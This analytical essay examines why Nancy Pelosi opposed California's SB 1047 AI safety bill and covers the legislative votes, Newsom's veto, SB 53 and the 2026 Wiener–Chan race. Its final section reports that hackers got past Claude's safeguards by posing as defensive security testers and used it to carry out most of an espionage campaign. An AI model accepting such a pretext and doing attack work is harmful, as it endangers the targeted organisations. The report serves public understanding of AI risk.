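Pelosi herself explained her opposition as a matter of conviction, and she was consistent, criticizing the bill in writing and again on the radio. Politico reports that less than an hour after Newsom vetoed it, she praised him on X, writing that "AI springs from California". Other San Francisco Democrats could reach the same view without any quarrel with Wiener. London Breed, the city's mayor and his longtime ally, wrote in an open letter that "more work needs to be done" before the state legislated.

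The claim that Pelosi believed Congress should regulate AI is an inference, drawn mostly from her statement's opening paragraphs on federal work and from the positions of the bill's other opponents. OpenAI and several trade associations made that argument outright, but Pelosi never did. Her support for Wiener's net neutrality bill in 2018 counts against the inference. In remarks published on her website, she said then that California's law would "lead the way" for the rest of the country, which she would not have said if she thought technology policy should always wait for the federal government.

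The 2018 bill restrained internet providers, so it is weak evidence of what she thought about rules for AI developers. Concern about innovation remains a plausible explanation, but her silence about the amendments makes it somewhat less likely, because anyone who mainly feared the burden on developers had good reason to ask whether the changes had reduced it. Evidence that she privately thought the bill harmless, or had backed similar duties for AI companies elsewhere, would count more strongly against this explanation.

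### Donors and constituents

Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, offers what it calls "the boring explanation", that Pelosi represented San Francisco and had many friends and donors among technology investors. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* describes Conway as a Democratic donor close to both Pelosi and Newsom, with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral, and says he reportedly lobbied hard against the bill.

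Neither account shows that Conway or any other donor asked Pelosi for the statement. Both are partisan, and Transformer's is an opinion piece written in anger at the veto. Conway's investments do not imply a single position on the bill, since OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic eventually gave it qualified support. His political support did not bind recipients either, since Wiener had received it and still wrote the bill.

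Donors may also have influenced Pelosi indirectly, through the colleagues she relied on. Lovely writes that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capitalists, and that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. But members of Congress from technology districts receive technology money whatever they think of a particular bill, so the donations alone don't show whether donors influenced Lofgren or she already agreed with them.

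Influence from constituents is a more plausible explanation and a less discreditable one. Politico notes that the House Democrats who opposed the bill had AI headquarters in their districts, and representatives are supposed to listen when local employers complain. Still, polls found that most California voters favored the bill, so if Pelosi was responding to constituents, they were probably those in the industry. A record of a donor's request, or of text supplied by a company, would show that this influence was a cause of her statement and not just a likely part of the background. Proof that Lofgren's and Li's arguments had persuaded her before anyone lobbied her would count against this explanation.

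### Her household's shares

Pelosi's 2023 financial disclosure shows that her husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in stocks and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The range is wide because members of Congress report asset values in broad bands. Astral Codex Ten speculates that these holdings may have influenced her, but concedes that this explanation is "more conspiratorial" than the one about donors.

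One weakness of this guess is that SB 1047 could hardly have moved the price of these shares much. Even the maximum fines were a fraction of a model's training cost, and each of the four companies was worth more than a trillion dollars. The companies also had different interests in the bill. Google opposed it, Microsoft was neutral, and Amazon, like Google, had invested in Anthropic. Nvidia mainly sells the chips that other companies use to train their models.

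An owner of technology shares may still come to see the industry's success as good in itself, and no disclosure form could rule that out. A well-timed trade by her household would be much better evidence that her investments influenced her position, but Astral Codex Ten does not identify one connected with the bill.

### The contest for her seat

Wiener wanted to succeed Pelosi in the House, and San Francisco's politicians knew it before SB 1047 existed. When Pelosi announced in September 2023 that she would run again, a labor hall full of local politicians stood and cheered. A Wiener supporter was among the few who stayed seated, and he was typing furious text messages, according to Mission Local. By August 2024, KQED was reporting that Wiener would probably run once Pelosi retired, possibly against her daughter Christine.

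Politico was the first to connect this with the bill, according to KQED. Pelosi rejected the idea on KQED's *Forum* on 29 August. She said of Politico, "They don't know what they're talking about," and said her position had "nothing to do with elections". In its account of the veto a month later, Politico repeated that her intervention was "widely seen as an effort to undercut Wiener" as he and her daughter approached a contest to succeed her.

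The ambition and the family interest are therefore well documented, but their link to the statement is an inference. "Widely seen" describes what observers believed, and Politico did not quote anyone who had heard of the link from Pelosi. Her denial is weak evidence against an electoral motive, since she would have denied one whether or not she had it.

Lofgren, Khanna and their colleagues had no daughter interested in Pelosi's seat, and they had opposed the bill earlier and in more detail. Their example shows that a Democrat in Congress could object on the merits. Pelosi added few arguments to theirs, so her statement looks somewhat unnecessary, which is the best circumstantial evidence for the rivalry explanation. But a former Speaker's statement attracts far more attention than a committee member's letter, so anyone who sincerely wanted to stop the bill had reason to want her to oppose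 it publicly.

Opposing the bill was also a poor way to hurt Wiener, its author, politically. Most voters liked the bill, and his work on AI later became a political asset. When Pelosi retired, NOTUS described him as a champion of technology regulation for many in the field. Perhaps she misjudged the politics in 2024, or cared more about denying him a legislative victory. A message or a witness from that August could confirm either possibility.

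### The race of 2025 and 2026

The expected contest between Wiener and Christine Pelosi never took place. Wiener had said he would wait for Nancy Pelosi to retire, but he entered the race on 22 October 2025, while she was still undecided. He told Axios, in *Scott Wiener launches bid for Pelosi's seat* (2025), that the filing deadline was only a few months away. The Washington Examiner's *Competition heats up for Nancy Pelosi's seat* reports that he moved up his announcement partly because Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former software engineer and congressional aide, was already running.

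Pelosi announced her retirement on 6 November, about two weeks after Wiener launched his campaign. Christine Pelosi ran for his state Senate seat instead, according to a Hoover Institution commentary. In May 2026 Nancy Pelosi endorsed Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor with strong labor union support. Chan beat Chakrabarti to second place in the June primary, which put her on the November ballot against Wiener.

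After endorsing Chan, Pelosi held fundraisers for her, won her endorsements from allies in Congress and lent her a senior adviser, The Daily Wire reports. "Nancy has basically taken over Connie's campaign," Wiener complained to Politico. Polls suggested that Wiener's lead had shrunk after Pelosi's endorsement, but *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026) put him ahead by 57 percent to 43 with 29 percent of votes counted. Chan conceded the next day, 4 November, according to *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026).

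Most of the AI money in the race supported Wiener. By early May he had raised more than $105,000 from donors connected with Anthropic and at least $65,000 from employees of OpenAI, which had opposed his bill, according to The Real Deal. Four Google DeepMind employees gave his campaign about $19,000, Mission Local reports. The donors gave as individuals, not on behalf of the companies. At least some of them cared about AI policy. Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Mission Local that he had given partly because no law required AI labs to tell the federal government about cybersecurity incidents.

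Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC supporting Wiener. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. Legis1 reports that Abundant Future spent much of its money attacking Chakrabarti in the primary. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million, but according to an article on Ted Lieu's office website, a spokesman said the gift was only for educating the public about AI policy. The gift therefore does not show that Anthropic paid for the attacks.

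Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include a16z and Conway, favors lighter AI regulation and opposes the AI safety groups. The Information reported in June that the two sides had so far fought each other directly only in a New York House race. Fortune (2026) traces AI companies' election spending back to the fight over SB 1047.

Not every opponent of SB 1047 remained an opponent of its author, Scott Wiener. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, fought the bill and thanked Newsom for vetoing it, but in 2026 he helped fund Abundant Future. Tan and Wiener agreed on other subjects, and The Intercept (2026) points to their shared opposition to new taxes on billionaires and large businesses.

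AI became a campaign issue in August 2026 after Wiener's campaign launched a chatbot, powered by Anthropic's Claude, that posed as Chan and mocked her record on housing and transit. It answered more than 5,000 questions in 27 hours, according to Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026). Critics said some answers relied on stereotypes about Chan, who emigrated from Hong Kong, and Pelosi and other Democratic leaders denounced the chatbot as a misuse of AI. Wiener accused Chan's staff of baiting the bot, which she denied. GrowSF's *Fake Outrage Season Is Here* (2026) sided with him and accused Pelosi of exaggerating the controversy. Wiener withdrew the chatbot and apologized. The dispute concerned race, gender and impersonation, not the safety tests that SB 1047 would have required.

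Pelosi's campaign against Wiener in 2026 does little to show whether she opposed SB 1047 out of rivalry or conviction, because it is about what one would expect in either case. Wiener had given her a new grievance since her 2024 statement by entering the race for her seat before she had said she would leave it. The Hoover commentary treats this as his main offense. Pelosi fought him even though her daughter was not a candidate for the House in 2026, so her hostility then did not depend on the family interest that people suspected two years earlier. The dispute over the bill may also have soured relations between them, in which case the hostility was partly a result of the statement and cannot be its cause.

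## The votes, the veto and the later record

Pelosi's statement of 16 August could have lost SB 1047 votes in the legislature later that month, or helped persuade Newsom to veto it in September.

### The letter to the Assembly Speaker

Lofgren and her Silicon Valley colleague Eshoo kept lobbying the legislature after Pelosi's statement. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the State Assembly, and sent Newsom a copy. They credited Wiener's amendments with adding "flexibility and clarity" and singled out the new public reporting as an improvement, but still thought the bill should not pass. They enclosed a memo by the Democratic staff of the House Science Committee on the amendments, which Pelosi's statement had not addressed.

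Another of their new arguments was that a California law could not stop people in other states from releasing modified open-weight models, which Californians could then download. This objection is weak because the bill's duties applied to developers doing business in California, wherever they released their models. It is stronger for foreign developers, because a California court would struggle to enforce the law against them.

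Another argument was that if only a few big companies had to comply with the bill, they could gain influence over the regulator. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted small firms to have a way to comply "with the same requirements as large firms". Regulators do sometimes end up serving the companies they oversee, but it is hard to see how small firms would benefit from requirements the bill had spared them.

Lofgren and Eshoo were also more explicit than Pelosi about federal authority. They wrote that they had often defended California's laws, including those on privacy and clean air, from federal preemption. In this case they thought the state should defer to Congress, because the United States was competing with China and only the federal government could negotiate international rules.

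Before a key vote, Lofgren also personally urged state lawmakers to reject the bill, according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. Rivas, whose district overlaps with hers, voted for it.

### The floor votes

| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 |
| Senate, concurrence vote, 29 August | 30 | 9 |

The Assembly figures come from the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Bustamante (2024) gives the Senate figures in a legal bulletin of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Two press releases from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener differ slightly. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives the Assembly vote as 49–15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29–9 for the concurrence vote, in which the Senate accepted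 the Assembly's amendments. Wiener's staff probably wrote both before the counts were final.

The Senate voted 32 to 1 for the bill in May and 30 to 9 in August. Six more senators voted in August, so most of the new opponents were probably senators who had not voted in May.

Comparing the two Senate votes gives little evidence of Pelosi's influence, because between them investors and startups campaigned against the bill, eight other members of Congress asked for a veto, and Wiener rewrote parts of it. The Assembly held no floor vote before her statement, so its 48–16 vote cannot be compared with an earlier one. A count of likely votes from just before 16 August would be more useful, but legislative leaders rarely publish such counts.

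According to the Journal, both of San Francisco's Assembly members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, voted for the bill despite Pelosi's opposition. Seven Democrats voted against it. Two of them, Evan Low and Luz Rivas, were running for the congressional seats that Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas were about to leave. Eshoo and Cárdenas had both signed the 15 August letter asking for a veto. Low and Rivas may have had other reasons, but if anyone in Congress influenced their votes, it was more likely Eshoo and Cárdenas than Pelosi.

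Thirteen more members, seven of them Democrats, answered the roll call that morning but did not vote on SB 1047. Lawmakers who don't want to offend either side often abstain, so some of the thirteen may have been responding to the opposition from Congress. The bill still received seven more votes than the 41 it needed.

The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. This mattered little in practice, because California's legislature had not overridden a governor for more than four decades. As the bill advanced, its opponents increasingly hoped that Newsom would veto it.

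### How trade groups used the Democrats' opposition

On 28 August eight organizations, including the Bay Area Council and the Chamber of Progress, sent Newsom a joint letter, which NetChoice (2024) published. They argued that the state should punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate how companies develop it. They called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" and complained that the amendments had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. They supported their case by quoting the eight House Democrats on how hard it is to control what users do, but did not mention Pelosi.

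The press release announcing the letter, the Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), did list Pelosi among the bill's growing number of opponents. The next day the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, put her first among the Washington policymakers who had warned about the bill. CCIA (2024) called her the House Minority Leader, a post she no longer held, and credited her with a warning about "unintended consequences" that she had attributed to Fei-Fei Li. It also called the bill's goals "well-intentioned, but poorly informed and ill-executed", close to Pelosi's "well-intentioned but ill informed".

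The eight members had supplied an argument that a lobbyist could use in a letter to the governor, while Pelosi's famous name and memorable phrase were more useful in a press release. The members and Pelosi both helped the industry show that its side included prominent Democrats.

### Newsom's reasons and Pelosi's

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom, like Pelosi, called the bill "well-intentioned" and worried about its effect on innovation. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Pelosi had pointed to the legislature's many other AI proposals, and Newsom had signed 17 AI bills that month, including some on deepfakes and labeling AI-generated content.

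Newsom's main criticism differed from Pelosi's. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He was right about the bill's scope, which excluded any model that cost less than $100 million to train, however dangerous.

Newsom's criticism is hard to reconcile with Pelosi's hope that small entrepreneurs and academics would dominate AI. Wiener had set the bill's threshold high to spare them. A law that followed Newsom's reasoning could cover smaller developers, including some of the people Pelosi wanted to protect.

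Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", he wrote, regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This argument is less convincing against SB 1047 than against a law on biased hiring software, where it would be a good one because the harm depends on the use. The same general-purpose model may summarize emails for one customer and help another break into a network. A developer cannot know in advance which customers it will have, so it has to test the model rather than each use.

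Newsom disagreed with some of the bill's opponents about the role of the states. He rejected the view that California had no part in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His position conflicts with Lofgren and Eshoo's advice to defer to Congress, but not with Pelosi's wish for California to lead.

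Newsom's veto message is closest to Lofgren's letters on the need for better evidence. Lofgren had called the science of AI safety immature, and Newsom wrote that any rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". After the veto, Lofgren repeated in a statement published by the House Science Committee Democrats that rules should rest on "empirical data". Newsom could have reached this view without her, because many of the bill's opponents held it. But if any member of Congress influenced his reasoning, it is more likely to have been Lofgren than Pelosi, who had not discussed the evidence.

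In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed Newsom's advice while he could still change the text.

### Other influences on Newsom

Newsom had doubts about regulating AI well before Pelosi's statement. At a symposium in May 2024, he warned against overregulating an important California industry, according to the local news site Lookout. In mid-September he said at a Salesforce conference, "I want to maintain our dominance." He added that signing "the wrong bills" over a few years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness. Politico called the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year.

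Newsom also had financial and political reasons to keep the industry happy. California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, so the technology sector's booms and slumps have a large effect on its budget. The bill's opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was frightening for anyone considering a run for president.

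The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* describes Newsom's close ties to the technology industry. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, had each given over $100,000 to help him fight a recall. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was godfather to his oldest child. Yet that year Newsom signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children, which trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed.

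Pressure also came from people and organizations other than rich companies. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, opposed SB 1047 because it thought the bill would shut out nonprofits and others who build on open-source software. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that he supported regulating AI. More than a hundred Hollywood figures asked Newsom to sign the bill.

Newsom himself gave the best evidence that personal appeals mattered. A few days before the veto, he said that the outcome of a bill like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. Politico describes Pelosi as close to him, so she could have been one of those people, but it does not report that they discussed the bill. Brice (2024) wrote in Fortune's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Pelosi had urged Newsom not to sign, but her August statement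 did not ask him for anything.

Newsom might have joked about the last caller even if he had already made up his mind. He had twice blocked bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks, over the objections of the powerful Teamsters union, so he did not need Pelosi's help to go against his allies. Her statement probably made a likely veto slightly easier to defend to other Democrats. It would have mattered more if she had been the first prominent Democrat to object, but eight of her colleagues had already asked for a veto.

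Pelosi thanked Newsom less than an hour after he announced the veto, in her post about AI springing from California. Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, also praised him, and Conway offered to help write a "responsible" framework. Pelosi's quick response shows how much she approved of the veto, but it doesn't show that she influenced it.

### Li's working group and SB 53

When Newsom announced the veto, he said that Li and other academics would help the state develop safeguards. Pelosi had recommended Li as a guide to better policy. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047, doubted that a group led by someone who had spoken out against safety rules would achieve anything.

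Olle was too pessimistic. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced the group's final report in June 2025. Li and her colleagues did not endorse any bill, but they recommended more openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of serious incidents and outside evaluation of models. SB 1047 had contained a version of each.

Wiener used the group's work in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its mandatory audits and its liability for failing to take reasonable care against critical harm. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047 it would have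 been at least $10 million for a first violation.

SB 53 contains the three measures Lofgren and Eshoo had praised in their letter to Rivas: public reporting, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. In that sense, SB 1047's opponents got much of the law they had said they could accept.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to very large models, using the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations. It places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had cited the focus on large models as a main reason for vetoing SB 1047, yet he signed SB 53 a year later. He may have changed his mind, or thought that excluding smaller models mattered less in a milder law. More likely, the burden and liability in SB 1047 had troubled him more than its threshold did.

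### Whether Congress acted

Pelosi had opened her statement with the work Biden and Congress were doing on AI. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance." In October 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Pelosi and her colleagues to lead on a federal law.

Much of the federal work they had cited soon ended. The House task force that Pelosi had mentioned published its report, with 89 recommendations, in December 2024. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. That year Congress passed a law against nonconsensual sexual images, including deepfakes, one of the present harms that Lofgren had wanted lawmakers to address. Congress also considered blocking state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the proposal.

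By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a safety law for the most powerful AI models. In June, Lofgren's committee, House Science, advanced a measure on a federal AI security center, Roll Call reported, but that was only a committee vote. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require risk assessments and outside testing.

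Wiener had predicted that Congress would be slow, and he was right about that. A state that deferred to Congress, as Lofgren and Eshoo advised, would have waited more than two years without getting a federal law. However, Pelosi and Lofgren could not have known in August 2024 who would win the presidential election, and Democrats did not control either chamber of the next Congress.

### Whether developers left California

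There has been no visible exodus of AI developers from California since SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic remain in San Francisco, and Google and Meta in Silicon Valley. In February 2026, Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX, his Texas-based rocket company. Musk already owned both companies and had supported SB 1047, so the merger is a poor example of a developer fleeing regulation.

This result counts against general warnings that any AI safety law would drive the industry out. It doesn't test Lofgren's more specific prediction about SB 1047, because SB 53 has no comparable liability and costs much less to comply with. Her worry about open-weight models is equally hard to test. Chinese companies had the best of these models by late 2026 despite the veto, but American companies might have been further behind if the bill had become law.

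### Whether the harms were hypothetical

Opponents' claim that the harms the bill targeted were hypothetical is now harder to defend for cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few key decisions.

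The hackers broke into only a few of their targets. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so people still had to check its results.

Officials had warned about AI and cybercrime before Pelosi's statement. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing techniques. In May 2024 the FBI's San Francisco office warned that criminals were using AI to write convincing scam messages and to clone voices.

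None of this met SB 1047's definition of a critical harm. It also doesn't show that the bill would have prevented the espionage campaign. Anthropic already tested its models for dangerous abilities, and the hackers still got past its safeguards by claiming their work was defensive testing for a security firm.

The opponents had a better case in 2024, when there was less evidence and Lofgren could fairly say that tests for dangerous abilities were immature. But the bill's supporters had argued that models would improve quickly and that lawmakers should act before harm occurred, and their forecast was more accurate on cyberattacks.
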